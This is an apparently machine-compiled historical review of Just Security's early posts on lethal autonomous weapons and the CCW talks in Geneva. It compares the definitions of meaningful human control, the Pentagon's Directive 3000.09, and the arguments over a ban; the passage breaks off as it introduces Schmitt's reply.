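# Just Security's early coverage of autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks, 2015 to 2018

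## Just Security, the Geneva talks and the first reports of 2013 and 2014

Just Security is an online forum on national security law and policy, based at New York University School of Law. In the autumn of 2013, within weeks of its launch, it began publishing posts on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments were then deciding whether to discuss them at the United Nations in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Diplomats there call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), though at the time they had not agreed on a definition. Campaigners and headline writers prefer "killer robots".

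Ryan Goodman, a law professor at NYU, and Steve Vladeck, then at American University, launched Just Security on September 23, 2013, as co-editors-in-chief. They meant it for officials, legislators, foreign policy experts and journalists, according to NYU Law's *New blog Just Security to launch, led by Ryan Goodman*. A reviewer at the law blog Opinio Juris, in *Welcome to the Blogosphere, Just Security!* (2013), welcomed it as the progressive counterpart to Lawfare, an older national security blog, but complained that it took no reader comments. Goodman still edits the site, and Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, has edited it with him since 2020. NYU's Reiss Center on Law and Security has housed the site since 2018, according to Orey's *Broadening the Conversation*.

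Just Security's posts differ from news reports mainly in who writes them. Granick (2013), in *Just Security Blog Launch*, told readers to expect mostly posts by the board of editors, with some guest posts and letters. In "Monday Reflections", a different editor each week looked back at the news or ahead to it, often to argue a case. The March 9, 2015 installment, *Beyond Drones*, argues that the Pentagon must develop autonomous weapons in public view, and ends with six suggestions for Congress, contractors, the press and others. By contrast, the reporter of the Arms Control Association's news story on the Geneva talks, *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*, collected conflicting comments from a US official, a former Bush administration official, a roboticist, a UN investigator and a campaigner, without trying to resolve their disagreements.

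Many of Just Security's authors were involved in the events they described, which matters a good deal for the posts of 2013 and 2014. The site now tells contributors to disclose any such involvement in the text or in a note, under rules last updated in October 2024.

### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text sets out the general terms, and separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, so states can add a protocol on a new weapon without reopening the rest. In 2014 the treaty had 117 states parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The forum's appeal is that it includes the states most able to build advanced weapons, but this is also its weakness, because each of them has a veto.

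Both sides of the later debate drew on the treaty's history. In 1995 the parties adopted Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons, before anyone had fielded them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cites that ban as a relevant precedent in *First UN meeting on killer robots*, a briefing for the 2014 talks. The CCW also restricts mines, but states that wanted a complete ban on antipersonnel mines could not get one by consensus, so they negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty separately, in the Ottawa process. The Oslo process likewise produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW. Some major military powers stayed out of both treaties.

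### Who selects the target

The clearest early account of what an autonomous weapon is came from Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had spoken as an invited expert at the May 2014 meeting and came away thinking that the participants did not know what they were talking about, in the literal sense that they used one word for very different machines. In a two-part guest post of July 9, 2014, *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre proposed to ask who selects the specific target, and sorted weapons by the answer. (Scharre disclosed having helped to shape the Defense Department's policy on the subject.)

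With a human *in the loop*, a person picks the target and the machine does the rest. Scharre's example is the air-to-air missile that a pilot fires at an aircraft too far away to see. A computer identifies the aircraft from radar and other data, and the pilot decides whether to attack but may be unable to recall the missile after launch. Some of these missiles find their target only in flight. They are still semi-autonomous, because the pilot chooses the aircraft or group of aircraft and fires so that nothing else will be in the seeker's view.

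With a human *on the loop*, the machine selects targets while a person watches and can intervene. The American Patriot air defense system has a wartime mode like this that fires at incoming threats that fit set parameters, without further action by the operator. But operators may not learn of a malfunction until the system fires at the wrong thing. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft twice in 2003, killing the pilots, and Scharre names incomplete human understanding of the system as a major factor in those incidents.

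When a human is *out of the loop*, the machine selects the target and nobody can step in. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy. Its operator launches it toward an area where enemy radars are likely to be, without knowing which radar it will hit. The Harpy then circles, searches, and dives into any radar that meets its criteria.

These categories depend on how a weapon is used as well as on its hardware. Scharre discusses an American weapon that scatters small heat-seeking munitions over tanks. If the pilot has seen a group of tanks and chosen to attack it, a human is in the loop. If the pilot released the weapon blindly over an area, it would be selecting its own targets. This is a problem for anyone drafting a treaty, because inspecting a weapon doesn't reveal how the person firing it intends to use it.

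### The decision of November 2013

Sarah Knuckey, a human rights lawyer at NYU and one of Just Security's founding editors, wrote the site's first posts on the subject. One post from that autumn, *Scientists from 37 Countries Call for Ban on Autonomous Lethal Targeting*, covered an appeal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and others that was founded in 2009. The signatories feared that nobody would be held accountable for killings by a machine, that the machines could not comply with the law, and that rival systems might interact in dangerous ways. Knuckey then laid out the main arguments for and against the weapons at about equal length. She also wrote that fully autonomous weapons able to carry out offensive operations did not yet exist, but by Scharre's definition the Harpy was already one.

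The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations seeking a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, launched in London on April 23, 2013 (Human Rights Watch, 2018). In May, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on the weapons to the Human Rights Council, and 20 states responded. By mid-November, 44 states had spoken on the matter, according to the Campaign's own *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014).

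On November 15 the CCW's parties agreed to hold a four-day "informal Meeting of Experts" in May 2014. Knuckey reported the decision the same day in *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* and reproduced the operative text. Under the limited mandate, the experts would meet "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS, and the chair would write a report under the chair's own responsibility. There would be no negotiations, and the report would not bind any state. Knuckey noted that the meeting was not directed at legal regulation, though it could be a first step towards it.

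Knuckey gave much of the credit to scientists, UN rapporteurs and civil society groups, who had pressed governments for four years. Knuckey had worked with some of them. A note at the foot of the post disclosed that Knuckey had been a senior adviser to the UN rapporteur at the time of a 2010 report on autonomous weapons, and occasionally gave ICRAC independent legal advice. The sequence of events does support the claim, since governments met the 2010 report largely with silence and began to speak only after the campaigning had intensified. But governments also had their own reasons. Wareham lists Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States as having asked in May for the topic to go to the CCW in particular. That forum suits a state wary of new law, because the state can be seen discussing the topic while keeping a veto.

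The most useful part of the post today is Knuckey's warning to be cautious about regulating autonomous weapons through the CCW. Knuckey pointed out that states had given up on the CCW for landmines and cluster munitions, largely because it was slow and could not reach consensus. Knuckey also noted that some were again arguing, as some had in those earlier disputes, that existing international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, was enough.

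On the other hand, Knuckey called the CCW's record of five protocols a success, which is a little generous. Three of the five came with the treaty itself in 1980, so the parties had added only two in the 33 years since. The laser ban also covered a narrow class of weapon that everyone could describe, whereas Knuckey's own post noted a lack of clarity about what "autonomous weapons systems" meant. Later events have supported the warning more than the hope. In November 2026 the parties, by then 128, agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

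### Knuckey's reports from the May 2014 meeting

Knuckey went to Geneva for the meeting of May 13 to 16, 2014, and posted on its first and last days. The opening post, *Start of first inter-governmental expert meeting on autonomous weapons*, sorts positions by theme and names states in brackets. About 30 states made opening statements, and all of them welcomed the discussion. Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan called for a ban. In Knuckey's account, Germany, Ireland and the Holy See were among the states that did not directly back a ban but wanted a principle of human control over decisions to kill, which some called "meaningful human control". Spain opposed a ban or moratorium until definitions had been discussed further, and Canada thought existing IHL seemed sufficient for now. Most governments took no explicit position.

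Knuckey's count of three states calling for a ban needs correcting. Wareham lists the Holy See as a fourth on that first day and Cuba as a fifth by the end of the week. The Arms Control Association's reporter names the same five. Knuckey was working from oral remarks on the day and probably took the Holy See's statement as a plea for human control. Even five was only about one in seventeen of the governments present, and the body could not adopt a ban if any of them objected.

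In the closing post, *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons*, Knuckey identified four issues for the future. First, autonomous weapons were now firmly on the international agenda, since the vast majority of states that made closing remarks wanted the CCW talks to continue. Second, many states, including Switzerland, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand, wanted ethics and politics, not only technology and law, at the center of the debate. Third, meaningful human control had become a central topic and a possible guiding principle. Fourth, states had affirmed the importance of weapons reviews, the legal checks that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires before a state uses a new weapon. Several states proposed sharing good practice on reviewing autonomy, which would be new because few outsiders know which governments conduct such reviews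 at all.

Germany, summing up, spoke of an "emerging consensus" that humans should keep meaningful control over targeting decisions, and Knuckey flagged the remark as important. In the same paragraph, Knuckey listed three states that did not fully agree. India would neither accept nor reject the principle without more discussion. The United States questioned whether it could usefully serve as the key guideline. Pakistan thought it did not go far enough, and that states which supported it should also support a ban. Germany described the general mood fairly, but naming these states was valuable because, under the CCW's rules, any one of them could keep the principle out of an agreed text.

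Neither May post repeats the disclosure note from November, though Knuckey did mention having moderated a side event on legal issues that week. It was part of the Campaign's lunchtime series, with speakers from Human Rights Watch and Amnesty. Another post that week, *Do women have anything to say about autonomous weapons?*, noted that no woman was on the list of expert speakers, which the diplomats' statements had not mentioned. Moyes (2014), in *Against gender discrimination in global policymaking*, counted 17 invited experts, all men. The organizers had suggested there were no suitable women, Moyes reported, but Knuckey had compiled a list of them.

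### Docherty's account of the same week

On May 23, a week after the meeting closed, Just Security published Docherty (2014), *Taking on "Killer Robots"*. Bonnie Docherty was a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign, and taught at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The post states that both institutions wanted a ban. It calls their 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which Docherty wrote, "groundbreaking".

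Docherty also found four areas of emerging agreement. More talks, ethical concern, and meaningful human control were also on Knuckey's list, but Docherty's fourth area was the relevance of international human rights law, while Knuckey's was weapons reviews. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had released a report on human rights law that same week. Knuckey had also heard frequent references to human rights, but the choice still fits Docherty's aims. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient can point to weapons reviews, and Docherty's post does not mention them. The post reports that "many countries" had emphasized meaningful human control, but not that India, the United States and Pakistan had objected to that language, each in its own way.

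In other respects, Docherty's post is the better record. Docherty gave the attendance as 87 countries, while Knuckey's posts mention only the 117 parties to the treaty, which a hasty reader could mistake for the attendance. Docherty correctly reported the number of states that supported a ban and conceded that most were reserving judgment. Unlike Knuckey's lists, Docherty's post also describes the disagreement over whether existing IHL could cope with these weapons and whether to act now or wait for the technology to improve.

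The post ends by calling on states to adopt national moratoria at once and to agree in November to three or four weeks of formal meetings in 2015. These would be held as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), with a new protocol as the declared goal. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), which the organization had brought to Geneva, already contained the main demands. Knuckey only predicted that governments would probably agree to continue talking in 2015. They held another informal meeting that year, but the GGE that Docherty wanted did not meet until November 2017.

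## The 2015 attempt to define "meaningful human control", and the Pentagon's directive

By the spring of 2015, diplomats had been discussing "meaningful human control" for a year without agreeing on what it meant. The British group Article 36 had coined the phrase in a 2013 paper on the United Kingdom's policy, and other campaigners and some governments had adopted it. On March 19, 2015, a month before the second round of talks in Geneva, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre tried to define it in a Just Security post, *Defining "Meaningful Human Control" Over Autonomous Weapons*. The post condenses their working paper from the same month, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre 2015).

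Horowitz and Scharre worried that without a definition the phrase would be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and that writing it into international agreements could then lead to bad policy. They also asked what it added to the law of armed conflict, which already obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian harm. Their working paper described two existing answers. Some people saw human control as a design principle that helps weapons comply with existing law. Others saw it as a new rule that could make a weapon illegal even if it satisfied all the existing ones. Horowitz and Scharre declined to choose between these views, although their definition leans towards compliance with existing law.

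### Three worries and three components

They found three worries behind the phrase. The first was an "accountability gap", in which a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, and no one answers for it because no one chose that target. Their example was the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The second was that people would off-load moral responsibility for killing. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgment as well as a legal one, and some argue that a human should make it even if a machine could do so lawfully. The third was that weapons would get out of control, since a malfunctioning autonomous weapon might attack many wrong targets.

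Their definition has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the military has designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

The working paper borrows a thought experiment to show what "meaningful human control" rules out. Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what the shots are for.

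Horowitz and Scharre derived the components by looking for what was common to the ways soldiers, pilots and sailors were already using weapons. They were partly responding to a stricter 2014 definition from ICRAC, the robot arms control committee, which required "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a means of calling off the attack. Scharre had already objected that, on a strict reading, this would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. That criticism of ICRAC's wording seems right, since a stone can't be called back after a catapult launches it.

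But a method that assumes today's weapons are under meaningful control, and derives the standard from them, can't show that one of them falls short. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire at incoming threats without a human decision on each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count these among their examples of effective control, on the grounds that trained operators clearly understand how the weapon will behave. Yet Scharre had named incomplete human understanding of the Patriot, one of these systems, as a major factor in the 2003 shootdowns. By Horowitz and Scharre's own standard of testing and training, it is hard to say that those crews had meaningful control.

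### The pilot and the Harpy

The post's main example, which Scharre had already used in 2014, is a fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, using radar data, the target's altitude and airspeed, and signals that help tell friend from foe.

Horowitz and Scharre say this pilot has meaningful human control, and their components support this. The decision is conscious and informed because the pilot weighs the readings and can decide not to fire, unlike the person watching the light bulb. The readings concern one aircraft or group of aircraft, so they help answer a definite legal question, whether the target is an enemy military aircraft, though they can be wrong. Testing and training matter most with missiles that find their target only after launch, because the pilot has to know where the missile will start searching and what else might be there.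 The pilot has meaningful control even though machines supplied all the sensor data and the missile may be impossible to recall.

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts for radars, isn't among the working paper's cases, though Scharre had discussed it at length eight months earlier. Launching one is a conscious decision, and an informed one up to a point, since the crew has reason to believe that enemy radars are in the area. The Harpy probably does well on testing and training too, because it follows fairly simple criteria that a crew can learn.

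It is unclear whether the crew has enough information about lawfulness, because that depends on what "the target" means. If the target is "enemy air defense radars in this area", the crew may know enough, since such radars are military objects. If it is the particular radar that the Harpy will hit, they don't know where it is or who lives next to it. A radar beside a hospital can give off the same signal as one in an empty field. The crew can estimate the risk to civilians across the whole area, but not at the point of impact, and the estimate becomes more outdated the longer the weapon circles.

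So the answer depends on the level at which a human must exercise control, which Horowitz and Scharre listed as an open question. Control could rest with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack, or the engineers who design the weapon. They also left open whether meaningful human control was the right concept, and they called their components a starting point. The components settle the case of the pilot, which hardly anyone disputed, but not the case the Geneva talks were about, a weapon that chooses its own target.

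Scharre thought the rarity of weapons like the Harpy was instructive. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that hunted for Soviet ships over the horizon, and withdrew it in the 1990s. Officers told him that the doctrine for using it was never well understood, because they didn't know where to fire it unless they already knew roughly where the ships were. He also pointed out that the Harpy's successor, the Harop, had put a person back in the loop, and argued that militaries generally prefer a link to a human because mistakes kill their own side and waste munitions.

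The Harop is weaker evidence than it looked. The Economist's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* (2019) described it as loitering unsupervised and following a radar's signal to its source. Both accounts could be right if the weapon has more than one mode, but then we can't infer how an army will use the weapon from the option of human control. Scharre did concede that enemy jamming would force the choice, since a weapon that has lost its link must either keep to targets a human has already picked or search for its own.

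### What Directive 3000.09 required

The United States already had a written standard, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued on November 21, 2012. Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate".

The 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, including systems that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. This category includes the pilot's missile, even if it locks on after launch, provided the crew uses tactics that keep other targets out of its view as much as possible.

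These definitions do not depend on how intelligent the machine is. Scharre defended that choice against people who wanted to reserve the word "autonomous" for machines with something closer to human reasoning. People tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a computer can do it, as happened with chess, so machines might never be judged to meet a standard of human-level reasoning. The Patriot had also shown that a fairly simple system can be dangerous. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, calls this functional approach the predominant view and notes that it also covers mundane systems that have existed for decades.

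Most weapons went through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. The directive required a special senior review only for systems outside certain categories, and it left some weapons out altogether:

| Kind of weapon | Example | Senior review under the 2012 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | The pilot's air-to-air missile | No |
| Human-supervised, defending crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and not selecting humans as targets | Automatic defense against incoming missiles | No |
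| Autonomous, using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A decoy that jams radars | No |
| Autonomous, using lethal force outside those limits | A weapon like the Harpy | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |
| Mines, cyber systems, unarmed drones, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand | A sea mine | None, because the directive did not apply |

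The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve at both stages of the review. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense could waive the review, but not the legal check. The exclusion for mines, read literally, would cover a weapon like the PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service that releases a homing torpedo. Scharre counted it and the Harpy as the only fully autonomous lethal weapons then in use.

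Many people misread the Pentagon's directive as a ban, including John Reed, the Just Security editor who wrote *Beyond Drones*, the March 2015 post against developing these weapons in secret. Reed told readers that under Pentagon policy a human must supervise autonomous robots and the weapons "cannot make the decision to kill". But the Pentagon could have built and fielded an American version of the Harpy with two rounds of signatures. The misreading is understandable, because the only lethal weapons that could choose targets without senior review were supervised defensive systems. Reed was right, however, that the directive was a policy and not a law, and that a later secretary of defense could change it.

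The Pentagon reissued the directive on January 25, 2023, when Horowitz was running its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The new text still contained no ban and kept the "appropriate levels" standard and the two-stage review. It added an exemption for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. The definition, as Hammerton quotes it in *LAWS Need Laws*, now refers to intervention "by an operator" instead of "a human operator", the 2012 wording.

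The 2015 definition fits the directive closely. Horowitz and Scharre explain what makes a weapon controllable by listing the directive's safeguards, including realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and time limits on operation. Scharre had disclosed in 2014 that he helped shape the policy, but the working paper's author note doesn't mention his role. A reader comparing the definition with the campaigners' version would want to know about that role, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

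### Control over each attack

Article 36 was firmer about the level at which human control was needed. In its 2013 paper, it called for control over individual attacks. One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. The operator also had to know why any specific object had been identified as a target. A Harpy's crew can't know that about a radar the weapon hasn't found yet, so the Harpy fails this test, or at least comes very close to failing.

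*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for the April 2016 talks, gave the fuller version. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State, and Richard Moyes was managing partner of the organization Article 36. They start from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to spare civilians. They infer that the drafters expected humans to judge each attack individually. On this reading, a general who approves a campaign has not exercised the necessary control over each attack within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

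The underlying worry is that autonomous weapons could stretch the terms of the law. If machines can strike scattered targets over days, governments will be tempted to call the whole operation one "attack", and a single human decision at the start would then satisfy the rules on paper. Roff and Moyes therefore think that simply insisting that weapons comply with the law doesn't help.

This is the strongest part of Roff and Moyes's case. Horowitz and Scharre have no real answer to it, because their definition requires enough information to ensure lawfulness but takes the meaning of "lawful" as given. But Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how far a single attack can extend in distance or time, so their argument partly replaces the question of what "meaningful" means with the question of what counts as an "attack". The United States has also never ratified Additional Protocol I, so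 an argument based on what its drafters intended carries less weight in Washington.

On other points the two camps were closer than the campaign rhetoric suggests. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's demand for "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness. They thought it unrealistic to require that a weapon can be aborted or redirected after launch. Roff and Moyes wanted a capacity for timely intervention, but they would let another system intervene, and "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. Neither side insisted on the word "meaningful". Article 36 accepted "appropriate" or "necessary" instead, and Scharre (2017), in *Remarks to UN on Autonomous Weapons*, also called the specific term less important.

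They differ more over what a definition is for. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a summary of the group's 2016 briefing, proposes to define lethal autonomous weapons systems as those "operating without the necessary forms of human control". The Pentagon's definition sorts weapons by function and leaves for later whether they are acceptable. Under Article 36's definition, states would have to agree on how much control is necessary before they could say which weapons they were discussing.

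### Testing, swarms and prediction

Later Just Security posts raised further problems for the 2015 definition, mostly without mentioning it. *Technology and Autonomy in Warfare*, published in October 2016, reviewed a study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. The board had found the department's testing methods inadequate for software that learns and adapts. If the board was right, the Pentagon could not yet show that a weapon using such software met the requirement for proper testing.

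The same post describes an operator who hands over more functions to the machine as a mission gets more complicated, so the superior who ordered the mission doesn't know in advance how autonomous the system will be. Its author still thought existing law could deal with accountability, because a superior is responsible if they knew or should have known that the system would act unlawfully. That standard works well enough for foreseeable failures, but it is less helpful when a system's behavior has changed since it was last tested.

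Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, objected to reasoning from existing weapons at all. In *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, published on September 6, 2016, Crootof argued that the choice of analogy settles most of the legal questions in advance, including what counts as meaningful human control. If the systems are weapons, they are lawful as a class because someone can use them in a discriminate way, but if they are combatants, they fail the legal test because they can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Crootof noted that supporters and opponents of a ban both switch between the two analogies as it suits them, and admitted to having added to the confusion.

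The closest analogy Crootof found was an animal, like the dogs that armies trained in the Second World War to carry explosives under tanks. Roff had made a similar comparison with marine mammals, suggesting that a commander might be liable for failing to train the system properly, as a handler would be. But there is little written law on animal combatants. Crootof's more practical point was that in a swarm, no single component need be an autonomous weapon. The US Navy, for example, was working on a system that could launch up to thirty small drones that communicate with one another. Horowitz and Scharre's components of meaningful human control assume an identifiable weapon and identifiable operators. Crootof wanted a new treaty, negotiated outside the CCW, but conceded that the political obstacles were large. Crootof (2018) developed the case against the analogies in a law review article.

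Lt. Col. Alan Schuller, a Marine Corps lawyer, took the opposite view of the law in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill*, on September 21, 2017. Schuller imagined an unmanned submarine that is authorized to attack hostile warships after months without human contact and learns to identify its targets better over time. Schuller argued that humans made the decision to attack when they programmed and sent the submarine, which itself decides nothing. They acted lawfully if they could reasonably predict which targets, or which class of targets, it would attack. Schuller also argued that international humanitarian law does not require human input close to the moment of the strike, and that a military bound by such a rule could lose a battle against a swarm that attacks faster than people can respond.

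Roff and Moyes also care about prediction, but they think it gets less reliable as a weapon covers more ground for longer, so they want a human to judge each attack. The Harpy passes Schuller's test fairly easily because its class of targets is known, but a commander who knows the class still doesn't know how many civilians will be near the radar it finds. Schuller's supporting example was the anti-tank mine, which can lie in place for a long time without being indiscriminate. Scharre had explained in 2014 that mines are a special case because they are very simple and someone knows where they are, neither of which would be true of the submarine.

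## Ban or regulate: the dispute of 2015 and a reply in 2017

Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from Human Rights Watch, saw a requirement for "meaningful human control" as equivalent to a ban, and the Campaign did not want it used as a standard for building better autonomous weapons. Wareham wrote in June 2015 that "the result is the same" whether states are required to keep a human in charge or prohibited from developing, producing or using the weapons. The two rules are equivalent only if control means control over each attack. Under Horowitz and Scharre's looser definition, a state could accept the control requirement and still argue that its Harpies complied.

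### The Campaign's case

Human Rights Watch set out its reasons in a 2015 article for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Some were the legal worries about compliance and accountability that ICRAC's signatories had raised in 2013.

Other reasons would apply even to a machine that obeyed every rule. Leaders who risk no soldiers' lives may go to war more readily. Rival states would feel they had to keep up, and autocrats could use the weapons against their own people. Many people also find it repugnant for a machine without compassion to decide who dies. Human Rights Watch ties this repugnance to the Martens Clause, which appears in the Geneva Conventions and elsewhere. The clause invokes the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that no specific rule covers.

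In *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch argued for banning autonomous weapons rather than limiting them to safe uses. It recalled that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a lawful strike on a lone target in an empty desert. Armies then used them in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch also expects a treaty to stigmatize a weapon even among states that refuse to sign. Its favorite precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the United States at first opposed.

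The proposed ban on development would cover only research on technology that has no use outside fully autonomous weapons, or that a developer explicitly intends for them. This would exempt ordinary AI research, as Human Rights Watch wanted, but it would also let a state perfect target recognition for piloted drones and come very close to developing the banned weapon without breaking the treaty.

### "Tiptoeing" and the April 2015 meeting

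Delegates from 90 countries met in Geneva from April 13 to 17, 2015, for the second informal meeting of experts. On May 5, Just Security published *US Needs to Stop Tiptoeing Around the “Killer Robots” Threat* (2015), which criticized the American position at the meeting. Wareham lists the post among the reviews of the meeting written by campaigners, though it quotes the Campaign as if from outside.

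According to the post, only the United States and Israel said they were keeping open the option of acquiring the weapons, and no other government spoke of their advantages. Canada, France and the United Kingdom said they would not pursue them but didn't support a ban. They preferred the American and German proposals for more transparency and sharing good practice on weapons reviews. The author thought states should not police themselves, and quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had told the meeting that national reviews "are not a substitute" for considering international limits. The post ends with a warning from the history of landmines. President Clinton called early for their "eventual elimination", but the United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty.

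Wareham's record of the meeting supports most of this, and adds Japan to the states that had no plans to acquire the weapons. It also shows that the British promise was worth less than it seems, because the United Kingdom didn't expect anyone to be able to build what it had renounced. The British delegation said that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". It listed ten questions that targeting staff ask before a strike, and thought that even the technology envisaged for the future couldn't produce a machine able to answer them. The post calls support for a ban "the next logical step" for a state that has renounced the weapons, but the Campaign's ban would have covered much simpler machines.

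The post also leaves out how little states agreed on the Campaign's central idea. Human Rights Watch (2015) told the meeting that nearly two-thirds of the government statements had cited the need for meaningful human control. Wareham's report gives a similar fraction for the opening debate, but it includes states that spoke of "effective" or "adequate" control. By her narrower count, 18 of the 32 states that spoke showed interest in "meaningful human control" itself. France called the notion too vague. India said its doubts had deepened since 2014, and China warned against assuming that silent states were in favor.

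The hardest question for supporters of a ban came from Greece, whose delegate asked what the legal basis for prohibiting the weapons would be if they could fully comply with IHL. The delegation was uncomfortable with leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, but the only legal principle it could think of was the Martens Clause, and it doubted that this was enough.

### The researchers' letter

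The AI researchers who entered the dispute that summer mostly avoided the legal question. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had told the April meeting that his field would damage its reputation by staying silent. On July 28, Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, presented an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people among the early signatories. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

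The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted an arms race if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. The signatories argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these need no rare and expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They expected the weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and sooner or later to be sold on the black market to terrorists, dictators and warlords. They therefore wanted "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

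An obvious objection is that a treaty between governments won't keep these weapons from a warlord if they are so cheap and easy to make. The signatories could answer that criminals rarely design weapons from scratch, and that the Kalashnikov is everywhere because armies ordered millions of them. Their argument depends on first stopping armies from ordering autonomous weapons.

The word "offensive" is a bigger problem. Human Rights Watch cited the letter as support for a prohibition, but the researchers asked to ban only offensive autonomous weapons, while the Campaign wanted to ban all fully autonomous ones. The researchers didn't define "offensive." An armed drone that circles a base to protect it could attack a town the next day with the same hardware and perhaps the same software.

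### Dunlap on bans that go out of date

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, had already argued against this kind of treaty in *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post Just Security published before the April meeting. He wrote that a ban on a particular weapon rests on a technological "snapshot in time". Engineers may later make the weapon less harmful, or doctors may learn to treat the injuries it causes, but the treaty would still ban it and soldiers would have to use something worse.

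One of Dunlap's examples was the ban on blinding lasers, which the ICRC had justified partly on the ground that no device could replace lost sight. Dunlap replied that many blind people live full lives, that bionic eyes were on the way, and that the law lets an army burn an enemy to death with a laser but not blind him. He questioned whether it is really better to be dead than blind. This is an effective debating point, but an army with blinding lasers would probably use them alongside its rifles, not in place of them. The protocol also covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and leaves other laser technology alone. It is therefore already based partly on a weapon's effect, which is consistent with Dunlap's proposal that the law "emphasize effects rather than weapons".

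Landmines suit his argument better. The 1997 treaty responded to antipersonnel mines that stay in the ground and kill civilians long after a war. It also bans the "smart" mines the United States had, which destroy or neutralize themselves after a set time. Dunlap gives the example of an air force that wants to close an enemy airfield. Self-neutralizing mines could close it for a limited time and leave the runway fit for relief flights. Under the treaty, the air force might have to blow up the runway instead. The ban does forbid a version of the weapon without the original's worst defect, though a live smart mine still can't tell a soldier from a child.

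Dunlap concluded that if armies follow the core principles of IHL (distinction, military necessity, avoiding unnecessary suffering, and proportionality), most bans on particular weapons are unnecessary. He also wrote that no treaty had even slightly reduced the use of "mine-like weapons", and pointed to the improvised bombs that had killed more than 2,500 Americans. But those bombs were planted by insurgents, who hadn't signed the treaty, so the number doesn't show how the treaty affected the armies of countries that had signed it.

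He said little about autonomous weapons. He called Human Rights Watch's campaign "ill-reasoned" and referred readers to Michael Schmitt for the legal argument.

### Schmitt's alternative to a ban

Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College and a Just Security editor, responded to the open letter on August 10, 2015, in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might be Smarter Than Banning Them*. He found the letter "viscerally appealing" but thought the debate needed more detail.

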